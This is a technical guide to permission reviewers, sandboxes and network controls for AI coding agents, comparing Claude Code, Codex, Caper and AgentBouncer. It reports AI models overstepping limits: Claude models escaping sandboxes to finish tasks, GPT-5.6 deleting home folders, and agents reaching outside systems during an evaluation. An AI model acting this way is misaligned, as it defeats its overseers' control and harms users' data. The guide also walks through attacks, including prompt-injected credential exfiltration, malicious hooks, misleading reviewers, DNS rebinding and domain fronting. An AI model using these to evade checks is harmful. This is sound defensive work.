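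Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose Manual may have been doing riskier work.

Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is a large improvement for someone who has turned prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. OpenAI warns that its testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and it does not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

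### Judging what a command does

Both model reviewers rely mainly on the text of a command and the conversation around it, so, like command rules, they can miss what the command will actually do. For example, `make clean && make` can delete temporary build files or the source code, depending on the project's Makefile.

Caper, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe, runs the command before deciding. It works in five steps:

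1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with outgoing network access turned off. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.
3. It condenses the record into a report of at most 8 kilobytes that lists changed files, connection attempts, output and any reading of password files.
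4. A language model compares the report with the user's task and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the result and passes the output to the agent. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In one test, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which looks like a routine dependency check. The report showed that the script had read `.env` and then tried to contact outside addresses, and Caper blocked it.

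Wu, Chen and colleagues used two benchmarks. SABER has 682 shell tasks in which a plausible request can lead to harm such as a leaked password or deleted data. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a false alarm. The table shows percentages of tasks.

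| Approval system | SABER: harm done | SABER: completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: harm done | YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | 17.6 | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 45.5 | 6.9 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
| Caper on its own | 6.7 | 48.6 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the two Claude Code rows, which used the same agent and the same reviewing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The auto mode row therefore does not measure Anthropic's classifier. The harm in YoloFS-Ext is also hidden where a reviewer of text can't find it, so the smaller improvement on SABER is probably a better guide to ordinary work.

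The main benefit of observing effects is fewer false alarms. Without the report of observed effects, Caper's reviewing model let harm through in 17.6 percent of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks and blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins. When the same model predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, it let harm through in 3.9 percent of the dangerous tasks, less than with observed effects. But it still blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins, because only a real run showed that a suspicious-looking tool was harmless.

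Caper adds little delay. The median review took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the snapshot system added about half a second to each allowed command. Model costs rose from $0.017 to $0.019 per task.

Caper's main weakness is that restoring a container does not undo changes made outside it, so Caper can't try out a deployment or a remote database change and then reverse it. A program might also detect the test environment or wait until later to do damage, and neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in this way.

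*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) approves or refuses individual system calls before the operating system carries them out. In the paper's example, a tool called `validate_patch` checks a code change as advertised and then tries to delete `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that holds group passwords. AgentBouncer refuses the deletion with an ordinary permission error and lets the rest of the tool run.

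A single coding task can produce tens of thousands of system calls, too many to send to a model. AgentBouncer settles most of them using a list of 60 permitted patterns, such as reading shared software libraries, or its earlier decisions in the same run. A language model decides the rest, an average of 7.8 out of 28,167 calls per task, based on whether the call is safe and whether the task needs it. For example, it can allow an edit to `~/.bashrc`, a file that runs whenever a terminal opens, if the user asked to change the terminal's settings, but refuse the same edit if the user asked for a new README. Network traffic goes through a proxy, so the model can also judge the full address and contents of web requests.

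Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of delivering them: a prompt injection, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned repository. They attached the resulting 340 attacks to real bug-fixing tasks. The defence AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.41 percent with no defence to 10.59 percent. Without an attack, the agent solved 72.94 percent of the tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47 percent without it.

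AgentSentinel, an existing system that observes similar events but reacts only after they happen, let 33.82 percent of the attacks succeed. LlamaGuard-Tool, which reads only the prompt and the tool call, let 11.47 percent succeed, close to AgentBouncer's rate, but it refused so many calls that the agent solved only 1.18 percent of attack-free tasks.

AgentBouncer's main overhead is time. The average attack-free task took 108 seconds instead of 60, and model costs rose by 38 percent, or $0.0036. Most of the attacks that got through consisted of steps that did not look clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. The model also has no access to what a program writes to a file, and 5 of the 20 attempts to put malicious code in `~/.bashrc` succeeded.

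Joos and Pradel tested only one agent, mini-swe-agent, and did not compare AgentBouncer with Caper, auto mode or Auto-review. AgentBouncer's 10.59 percent and Caper's 6.7 percent come from different tests, so readers can't use them to judge which system is safer.

### What the error rates mean in a working day

Suppose reviewers judge *N* actions a day and a share *h* of them are harmful. If the false-alarm rate is *f* and the miss rate is *m*, then:

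- harmless actions blocked = *N*(1 − *h*)*f*
- harmful actions stopped = *Nh*(1 − *m*)
- harmful actions passed = *Nhm*

Suppose a company has 50 developers, and each developer's agents produce 200 actions a day that need review, so *N* is 10,000. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, which is a guess for illustration, that makes ten harmful actions a day. The table applies the catch rate from Anthropic's tester experiment to human review, and the rates from its staff data to auto mode.

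| Reviewer | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Prompts or blocks a day | Harmful actions passed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0 | 10 |
| A person at every prompt | Unknown | 86.4% | 10,000 | 8.6 |
| Auto mode's first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 858 | 0.7 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 48 | 1.7 |

Full auto mode blocks about one action per developer per day. Around 40 of the company's 48 daily blocks are false alarms, even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, because harmless actions are far more common than harmful ones. Most blocks don't need to interrupt anyone. If three in seven blocks reached a person, as in OpenAI's snapshot, the whole company would get about 21 questions a day instead of 10,000. That ratio comes from only seven refusals in a different product, so it is a rough guide at best.

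Used alone, the first stage would let through one fewer harmful action a day but block about 810 more actions. Anthropic's choice to add the second stage makes sense if something else, such as a sandbox, limits the damage from harmful actions that get through. Otherwise, nothing limits the damage from 1.7 harmful actions a day, or 425 over a working year of 250 days.

The number of harmful actions passed depends heavily on the guess about *h*. If one action in 100 were harmful, auto mode would pass 17 harmful actions a day, while the number of false alarms would barely change. The miss rate also comes from a small sample, and its confidence interval alone means the result in the table could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3 a day. Caper and AgentBouncer can't be included in this calculation because their published results count harmed tasks and successful attacks instead of errors per action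 reviewed.

### What should always reach a person

The ask list should already send a person any request to publish a package, deploy or change a live database. Model reviewers are weak at judging consent, and a snapshot can't reverse a change on someone else's server, so most teams should add:

- deleting remote data, branches or cloud resources, or any folder outside the project
- merging into the main branch
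- granting access, changing credentials or turning off security checks
- sending private code or data to a new destination

Deletion belongs on the list even without an attacker. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that points to the user's home folder, as a temporary folder, then mistakenly deleted the real home folder. This happened mostly with full access on and both the sandbox and Auto-review off.

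Auto mode blocks many of the listed actions by default, but it lets the agent push to the project's main branch without asking. A team that wants a person to approve each push needs an ask rule. A rule for `git push *` misses the variant `git -C <dir> push`, so a strict checkpoint also needs a hook that inspects the whole command.

In Codex, Auto-review answers eligible approval requests in place of the user. To leave these decisions to a person, a team can use manual approval, or forbid the agent from running a command and have someone run it by hand. In unattended runs, the agent can also prepare a deployment and leave the final command to a developer.

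The person also needs enough information to decide. For a deletion or deployment, that means the exact target and, where possible, a diff or preview of the change. Anthropic advises users reviewing blocked actions to read the command itself rather than the description beside it, because the agent may have written the description.

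## Confining commands with a sandbox

A sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs, whereas approval only controls whether it may start. For example, if a developer approves `npm test` and one of the project's dependencies then tries to change a file in the home folder, the sandbox can stop the change even though nobody foresaw it.

A sandbox's protection doesn't depend on a person or a model judging the command correctly. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, considers it especially important for smaller models, which make more mistakes and are easier to trick with prompt injection. Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, describes user-controlled limits on file and network access on macOS, Linux and Windows. Bolin writes that OpenAI treats these limits as one layer of defence on top of its work on training and alignment.

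### How an operating system confines a command

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel normally checks only whether the user who started the program has permission. A coding agent's commands run under the developer's user account, so they usually pass this check. A sandbox adds a stricter check to the same requests.

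The harness sets the restrictions before the command runs, and every process the command starts inherits them. If `npm test` launches Node, which launches a test runner, which launches a shell script, all of them run under the same restrictions.

On macOS, both Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system. The harness supplies a profile that lists permitted and forbidden operations, and the kernel checks each request against it.

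Linux has several tools that each handle part of sandboxing. Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the file system, in which the project folder can be writable, the rest of the disk read-only and some folders missing. Landlock lets a process limit itself to a list of permitted folders, and neither the process nor its children can loosen that limit later. Seccomp filters requests to the kernel by type. It can refuse requests to open network connections, but it can't tell one file path from another, so a sandbox needs another tool to control file access.

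Claude Code uses bubblewrap on Linux. In November 2025, Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025).

Suppose the project is in `~/shop` and Claude Code runs its tests in a Linux sandbox. The test runner saves a report to `~/shop/coverage/report.html`, which the kernel allows because the project folder is writable. A dependency then tries to add a line to `~/.bashrc` that would run the next time a terminal opens. That file is outside the project folder, so the kernel blocks the write and returns an error. Without the sandbox, both writes would have succeeded, because the developer's account may edit both files.

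### The Codex sandbox on Windows

Wiesen reports in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows has no ready-made sandbox that suits a coding agent. OpenAI considered and rejected three existing tools. AppContainer works for apps whose needs are known in advance, but Codex may run any shell, build tool or package manager. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, which would cut Codex off from the developer's files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it. The third tool labels processes and files by trust level, but labelling a project as low-trust would let every low-trust process write to it, not just Codex.

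OpenAI instead combined several basic Windows features. Windows gives each user and group a security identifier, and each file has an access list that specifies which identifiers may read or change it. Codex creates an extra identifier, `sandbox-write`, which belongs to no real user. It gives this identifier write access to the project folder and any other folders the user has made writable.

Codex then starts each command with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows check every write twice. Let *u* be the account that runs the command, and let *R* contain three identifiers: Everyone, the current login session and `sandbox-write`. Then:

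write to *f* succeeds ⇔ *u* may write to *f*, and at least one *r* ∈ *R* may write to *f*

When the test runner saves its report in the project folder, the second check passes because `sandbox-write` has access there. If a dependency tries to change a file in the developer's Documents folder, none of the three identifiers normally has write access, so Windows blocks the change. But because Everyone is in *R*, sandboxed commands can still write to any folder that every user of the computer may write to.

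The first prototype needed no administrator rights, but it controlled network access poorly. It set environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address and placed a fake `ssh` program ahead of the real one. A program that ignored the variables or opened its own connection could still reach the internet.

Windows Firewall can block traffic reliably, but its rules can't apply only to commands that run with a particular restricted token. The current version therefore runs commands under one of two accounts that Codex creates. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline` but not from `CodexSandboxOnline`.

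The separate accounts make the sandbox harder to set up. Someone with administrator rights has to approve the setup, and the new accounts can't normally read the developer's profile folder. Codex grants them read access to that folder and to common system folders. It does this in the background because changing many access lists is slow, and its list of folders may be incomplete. A command may therefore fail to read a file that the developer can open.

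### What each sandbox allows by default

The table compares the defaults in Anthropic's documentation from May 2026 with those on OpenAI's pages from March to July 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| When the sandbox is on | After someone turns it on, for example with `/sandbox` | From the first command |
| What commands can read | The whole computer, except certain denied folders | Files almost anywhere |
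| What commands can change | The current folder and its subfolders | The workspace and the system's temporary folders |
| Read-only paths inside the project | Any that a `denyWrite` setting or an `Edit` deny rule covers | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` |
| Network | Approved domains only, through a proxy | Off |
| When a command needs more | Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, with approval | Codex asks for approval |

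The Codex column describes `workspace-write`, the default mode for local work. OpenAI says that in `read-only` mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. The `danger-full-access` mode removes the sandbox. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a fourth mode, `external-sandbox`, intended for when Codex already runs in a container. This mode enforces nothing locally, so commands run unconfined if there is no container.

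Codex protects `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` and everything inside them. If `.git` is a pointer to a repository stored elsewhere, Codex also protects that location. Files in these folders can affect what happens later outside the sandbox. For example, a hook planted in `.git` could run with the developer's full rights the next time the developer commits by hand. Because `git commit` also writes to `.git`, the agent needs approval to commit.

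Neither default does much to stop a sandboxed command from reading secrets. SSH keys and cloud passwords usually sit in the home folder, which the command can read. The network limits may stop it from sending them out, but anything it prints still goes to the model's provider.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 test in which a researcher at the company tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included an instruction to read `~/.aws/credentials`, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on network access and readable files would have stopped the attack.

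In Claude Code, a team can close most of this gap by setting `denyRead` to `~/` and `allowRead` to `.`, which hides the home folder except for the project. These lines belong in the project's settings because in a developer's personal settings the dot refers to `~/.claude`, and the agent's commands could no longer read the project. Programs installed under the home folder, including those installed by many Node and Python version managers, need their own `allowRead` entries.

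Sandbox settings also use a different path syntax from the file rules described earlier. The absolute path `/tmp/build` is written as is in a sandbox setting, but a `Read` rule needs two leading slashes, as in `//tmp/build`. A path copied from one list to the other may protect the wrong folder.

Extra write access needs as much care as read access. Anthropic warns against letting commands write to shell startup files or to folders that hold the user's programs, because another process may later run the altered files outside the sandbox. Files inside the project pose a similar risk, because a sandboxed agent can change a script in `package.json` that the developer later runs in an ordinary terminal, outside the sandbox. The sandbox also doesn't protect uncommitted work in the project from deletion.

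### Leaving the sandbox

Some legitimate commands fail in a sandbox. According to Anthropic, Docker and Watchman, a program that watches files for changes, don't work in Claude Code's sandbox. Users of the Jest test runner can turn Watchman off with `jest --no-watchman`. For Docker, Anthropic suggests adding `docker *` to `excludedCommands`, a list of commands that run outside the sandbox.

That exception is large, because a command that can start a container can usually give the container access to other folders on the disk. Letting sandboxed commands use Docker's control socket is no safer. Anthropic says this would effectively give them access to the host system.

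When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside the sandbox using the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. The retry goes through the normal permission process, so the sandbox still depends partly on the judgement it was supposed to replace. Anthropic notes that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead Claude Code to run something unconfined. It has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents these unsandboxed retries, and every command must then run in the sandbox or be on the `excludedCommands` list.

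Codex has separate settings for approval prompts and the sandbox. With the approval policy `on-request`, Codex requests approval when it needs to go outside the sandbox, and the `approvals_reviewer` setting sends eligible requests to the user or to Auto-review. With `never`, Codex does what it can within the sandbox's limits without requesting approval. OpenAI defines full access as the combination of `never` and `danger-full-access`. A team that wants an unattended agent can choose `never` and keep the sandbox on.

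People turn off a sandbox that gets in their way too often. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's default limits frustrate users by blocking ordinary network calls and simple Python scripts, and that some users respond by switching to full access. A slightly wider sandbox protects more than a strict one that developers turn off. When a tool has to write to one folder outside the project, Anthropic recommends adding that folder to `allowWrite` instead of running the tool outside the sandbox.

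### What runs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers only the commands Claude runs through its Bash tool and the processes those commands start, according to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation. The built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. When Claude controls the screen, it works on the developer's actual desktop, where a separate prompt controls access to each application.

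The permission rules govern the file tools instead. Claude Code adds the paths in `Read` and `Edit` deny rules to the sandbox's limits, so a rule such as `Read(.env)` covers both the file tools and the commands. The script in the earlier example, `node scripts/report.js`, could open `.env` despite this rule, but with the sandbox on, the operating system blocks it. A secret file still needs a `Read` deny rule, because a path listed only under `denyRead` is closed to commands but the file-reading tool can open it if the permission rules allow it.

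Hooks are risky because a repository can supply them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the most direct case, a developer cloned a repository to review a change, and its `.claude/settings.json` defined a hook. Claude Code read the file during startup and ran the attacker's hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it processes a project's settings. A developer who accepts without looking at those settings can still run a malicious hook outside the sandbox.

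MCP servers need a sandbox of their own. Anthropic has published its sandbox software as a separate package, and putting `npx @anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime` before a command runs it in the sandbox. Codex has a `codex sandbox` command for the same purpose, which Bolin illustrates with an MCP server. A server that manages cloud accounts may still need powerful credentials and an open connection, in which case a sandbox can't prevent it from misusing them.

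### When the sandbox does not start

Claude Code's sandbox "fails open" by default, meaning that if it can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. Permission rules and approvals still apply, but nothing limits a command once it is running.

This can easily happen on Linux. Claude Code needs two packages there, `bubblewrap` and `socat`, and a new machine may have neither. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy also prevents bubblewrap from creating the isolated environment it needs, so an administrator has to add an exception. The first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) can't run the sandbox. As of May 2026, the sandbox also didn't run on Windows outside WSL, though Anthropic planned to add support.

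A developer at a terminal may notice the warning, but in an automated build there may be nobody to read it. The settings file looks the same whether or not the sandbox is running, so an auditor who reads only that file will conclude that it is on. A quick check is to have the agent create a file in the home folder with a shell command. If the sandbox is running, the command should fail or lead to a request to leave the sandbox.

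Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` turns the warning into an error. Anthropic intends the setting for organisations that require sandboxing, but it means a missing package stops people from working until someone installs it. The project settings below combine it with the two other restrictions described above.

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
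    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

Developers can still add paths in their personal settings, because Claude Code merges the lists from every settings file. Only managed settings can prevent that.

### What the 84 percent figure measures

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use. The article gives no sample size, time period or method.

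Much of the reduction comes directly from the design of Claude Code's sandbox, whose auto-allow mode runs sandboxed commands without asking, even when the file tools would need approval to make the same change. This mode still asks before running an `rm` command that targets the home folder or another critical location. The sandbox's other mode enforces the same limits but keeps the usual prompts, so a team using it would see little or no reduction.

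The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, how much damage commands did inside the project, or how many commands failed because of the sandbox. It also doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. They might, since the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. But many of the remaining prompts are requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, so approving one without reading it can do more harm than before.

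Anthropic also measured the reduction against a version of Claude Code that required a person to approve most commands. Now that a classifier handles most approvals by default, turning on the sandbox will probably eliminate far fewer prompts for a typical user.

### Containers and virtual machines

A built-in sandbox starts with the developer's whole machine and takes access away. A container or virtual machine starts with its own file system, and someone adds the folders the agent needs. Unless someone adds the home folder, the agent can't read the keys in it, so nobody has to remember to block them.

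Ordinary containers and built-in sandboxes both share the host computer's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let a program escape from either one. Some systems reduce this risk with gVisor, which handles most of a container's system calls itself. Anthropic uses gVisor on its servers for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service. A virtual machine has a separate kernel, and a program that takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. A microVM is a virtual machine that leaves out most of the simulated hardware to start faster.

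Anthropic ranks its products by how much delay isolation adds, but publishes no timings. Claude Code's built-in sandbox adds very little, the chat service has to start a container, and Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, has to boot a full virtual machine. Anthropic chose the virtual machine because Cowork's users often can't judge shell commands, so their approvals would provide little protection.

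A shared folder is the main remaining exposure. Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. The software must also follow symbolic links before it checks a path. Otherwise, a link inside the shared folder could give access to files elsewhere on the computer.

Isolation also hides an agent's activity from security software. Many companies run endpoint detection, which checks the programs on each laptop for signs of an attack, but it can't monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, though Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that has to monitor its laptops may therefore prefer weaker isolation that keeps the agent's activity visible to its security software.

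Containers and built-in sandboxes don't combine easily. To run Claude Code's Linux sandbox in an unprivileged Docker container, a user has to turn on the `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting. Anthropic says this setting weakens security considerably and suits only cases where something else, such as the container, provides the isolation.

### External sandboxes

In most container setups, the whole agent runs inside the container. With an external sandbox, the agent runs on the developer's computer and sends each command to the sandbox, which runs it and returns the output.

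Willison released three prototypes in November 2026. One runs a small Linux system in an emulator written in WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code safely inside another program. The other two use Apple Containers and QEMU, a program for running virtual machines. All three accept commands the same way and work with Claude Code, Codex and an agent called Pi.

For the WebAssembly version, a developer needs Node.js and two commands:

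1. The first command starts the sandbox and shares the project folder with it.
2. The second starts Pi with its built-in tools turned off, so that Pi reads files, edits them and runs commands only through the sandbox.

Pi can then use the project folder and nothing else on the machine. This restriction also covers Pi's file tools, whereas Claude Code's file tools run outside its sandbox. The sandbox has no network access unless the developer opens a proxy to particular hosts.

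The proxy also handles credentials. When a command calls a service that needs an API key, it sends the request without the key, and the proxy adds the key before forwarding the request. A hijacked agent can still misuse the service while it has access, but it can't steal the key and use it elsewhere.

Claude Code on the web similarly gives git a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks details such as the branch git is pushing to, then attaches the real GitHub token. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes stored network secrets that a cloud session can use without being able to read them.

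Willison keeps the agent outside the sandbox so that it can't modify itself or its immediate surroundings, which makes the boundary easier to audit. Anthropic first put all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, so that no outside process had the authority to grant exceptions, but Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent out, while the code it executes still runs in the virtual machine, and reports that security barely changed. The agent's location therefore seems to matter less than whether anything outside the sandbox can run a command unconfined.

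These prototypes are new and have little track record. In Anthropic's experience, hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp held up well, and the failures were in parts it built itself. This suggests that the new software connecting the agent to the sandbox deserves closer inspection than QEMU. For developers who prefer a packaged product, *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for the company Kudelski Security, compares nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell.

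### Choosing a boundary

| | Built-in sandbox | Container | Virtual machine or microVM | Willison's external sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What separates commands from the computer | The computer's own kernel | The same kernel, or gVisor | A hypervisor and a separate kernel | An emulator or virtual machine |
| Start-up cost | Very little | Starting a container | Booting a system, faster with a microVM | Booting a small Linux system |
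| Keys in the home folder | Readable by default | Absent unless someone shares them | Absent unless someone shares them | Absent, and the proxy can add keys to requests |
| What tends to break | Docker, Watchman and tools that write outside the project | Tools and services installed on the host | The same, along with endpoint detection | Local databases and services |

Running commands in a separate Linux system creates problems on a Mac or Windows computer. Packages with parts compiled for macOS won't run there, so the developer has to install them again inside the sandbox. Willison's WebAssembly version emulates a 32-bit processor, so it can't run programs that come only in 64-bit form, and emulation is slower than running code directly.

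Tests often need a database or another service on the developer's machine or company network. O'Shei (2026), in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*, warns that tests fail when the sandbox can't reach those services, which tempts developers to keep adding network exceptions until little isolation remains. It is safer to run a disposable database filled with invented data inside the sandbox. This takes work to set up, but it keeps mistaken commands away from real records.

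For everyday work on a familiar project, a built-in sandbox with the home folder hidden is usually the best choice, because it takes little effort to use and developers are likely to leave it on. A virtual machine is worth the extra trouble when the agent runs unattended, works on code from strangers or uses a model that is easy to mislead. In those cases, there may be nobody to refuse a bad request, and the agent is more likely to make one.

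## Limiting what the agent can reach on the network

A sandbox can also control where commands connect. A team can turn network access off, allow only listed destinations, or leave it open. Turning it off isn't always practical, because installing a package or fetching code needs a connection.

### No network, listed destinations or open access

Without network access, a command can't upload a password or download malware, even if a prompt injection causes the agent to run it. Codex blocked network access by default on developers' machines as of May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The agent can still edit code and run tests that need no outside service, but `npm install` fails if it has to download anything. Codex then asks the user for approval to run the command outside the sandbox, where it can reach the whole internet, not just the package registry.

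Codex's setting affects only commands, so the harness can still send prompts to the model. Docker's *Policies* describes a stricter preset called Locked Down, which blocks all outgoing traffic, including requests to model providers. An agent in a sandbox with this preset can't use an outside model until someone permits the model's address.

A list of permitted destinations keeps common tools working. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, commands can reach only approved domains, and a request for a new domain triggers an approval prompt. Docker's Balanced preset starts with a longer list that covers AI providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services.

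Unrestricted network access doesn't break any tools, but it lets any command send whatever it can read to any address. This can cause problems even without an attacker. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* (November 2026) reports that agents using the Qwen3.8 model tried to contact Alibaba Cloud addresses that the model invented, for reasons nobody outside Alibaba knows. Unrestricted access is reasonable on a disposable machine with no private code or keys. Most projects need only a short list of allowed addresses, and many individual tasks need no network access.

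### How an egress proxy decides

Claude Code and Codex can both run an egress proxy on the developer's own machine. Suppose the agent runs `npm install`, which has to download packages from `registry.npmjs.org`:

1. The harness starts the proxy outside the sandbox and passes its address to the command in environment variables. In Codex, the proxy accepts connections only from the same machine by default, as Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, explains.
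2. npm reads the variable and asks the proxy to connect it to `registry.npmjs.org`.
3. The proxy compares that host name with its lists of allowed and denied domains.
4. Codex also looks up the host's numerical address. It blocks the request if the lookup fails or the address belongs to a private network.
5. If the request passes, the proxy opens the connection and relays the data. If the domain is new, Claude Code asks the user, who can refuse, allow it once or allow it permanently. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse new domains without asking.

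A program can ignore the proxy environment variables, so the sandbox also has to block direct connections. The resulting error can confuse a user who has turned network access on. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user's tests failed with the error `ENETUNREACH` even though their cloud environment had internet access. Another user replied that Node's `fetch` needed the proxy variable. In a separate forum thread, `ping` failed for a similar reason, because it doesn't use web protocols. Adding domains to the list doesn't fix either problem.

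A faulty network block may not produce an error. In InsiderLLM's test, a Linux service setting that was supposed to cut off the network let all traffic through. A firewall rule meant to block only the agent also interfered with other users' connections. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation reached outside systems, according to the independent evaluator METR.

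Two commands run in the sandbox give a basic check of the network limits. `curl https://example.com` should fail if that domain isn't on the allowlist. `curl --noproxy '*' https://example.com` tries to connect without the proxy, so it should fail even if the domain is on the allowlist.

### Matching domains and addresses

Let *A* be the set of allow rules and *D* the set of deny rules. For an ordinary internet host *h*, Codex's policy is:

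pass(*h*) ⇔ *h* matches a rule in *A*, *h* matches no rule in *D*, and *h* has a public address

A denial always takes precedence, and an empty allow-list blocks everything. Products interpret the same domain differently, as the table shows for two hosts.

| Allow rule | `example.com` | `api.example.com` |
|---|---|---|
| `example.com` in Codex | Allowed | Blocked |
| `*.example.com` in Codex | Blocked | Allowed |
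| `**.example.com` in Codex | Allowed | Allowed |
| `example.com` in GitHub's Copilot coding agent | Allowed | Allowed |

GitHub's *Network Permissions*, which covers AI agents in GitHub's automated workflows, also treats a plain domain as including its subdomains. A list copied from Codex to either GitHub product may therefore permit more hosts than its author intended, and one copied from GitHub to Codex may break tools that use a subdomain.

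In Codex, an allow rule for `*` permits every public host that no other rule denies. Vaughan's sample policy, from June 2026, ends with a rule that denies `*`, but according to OpenAI's May documentation, Codex accepts a bare asterisk only in allow rules. The final rule shouldn't be necessary anyway, because Codex already blocks unlisted hosts.

Codex has one setting that gives commands network access and another that sends their traffic through the proxy. They combine as follows in the `workspace-write` sandbox:

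| `network_access` | `network_proxy` | What commands can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Nothing |
| Off | On | Nothing |
| On | Off | Any destination |
| On | On | Destinations that the network policy allows |

The third row shows the easiest mistake to make. A developer who turns on `network_access` to get `npm install` working also gives every other command unrestricted network access, unless the proxy is on too.

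Private addresses have stricter rules because they often belong to company systems with little protection against someone already inside the network. Codex blocks a host name that resolves to a private address even if the name is on the allow-list. To permit one local destination, a user must list `localhost` or the exact IP address. Setting `allow_local_binding` to `true` allows broader access to local and private networks.

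OpenAI's own policy, published in May 2026, turns on `allow_local_binding` so that Codex can use `localhost`. A team that also needs `localhost` can instead add a rule for it, which grants less access. OpenAI's policy also allows its own subdomains and a Microsoft login site, denies the text-sharing site `pastebin.com`, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

An attacker can get past the address check with DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain resolves to a public address during the check and then to a private one when the connection opens. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends additional network controls where hostile DNS servers are a concern.

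### What a domain list leaves open

A list of allowed domains controls where a command can connect, but not what it sends. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a developer asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue that contains hidden instructions to run a command that sends the latest commit to `httpbin.org`. The upload is blocked if the list omits `httpbin.org`. But if the list includes `github.com`, an attacker can rewrite the command to post the code to their own GitHub repository, using their own login token.

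Anthropic warns that allowing access to broad domains such as `github.com` can give attackers a way to steal data. Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't distinguish an ordinary code download from an upload to an attacker's repository.

Some products offer finer limits. Codex's cloud settings can restrict requests to the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods, which normally only retrieve information. This blocks the `httpbin.org` upload, which uses POST. A script can still leak a secret by putting it in the URL of a GET request. Git's usual web protocol also uses POST to fetch code, so the restriction can break `git fetch`.

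For stronger control, Anthropic suggests a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. This requires installing the proxy's certificate inside the sandbox so that programs trust it. The proxy can then read everything that passes through it, including login tokens, so it needs careful protection.

A permitted host name can also lead to sites that aren't on the list. Many websites share a content delivery network, a group of servers that delivers their files. With domain fronting, a program gives the proxy a permitted name but puts a different name in the encrypted request, and the shared server may send the request to the second site. E2B's *Internet access*, the documentation for a service that runs agent sandboxes, warns of a similar problem with shared storage and recommends dedicated endpoints for stricter isolation.

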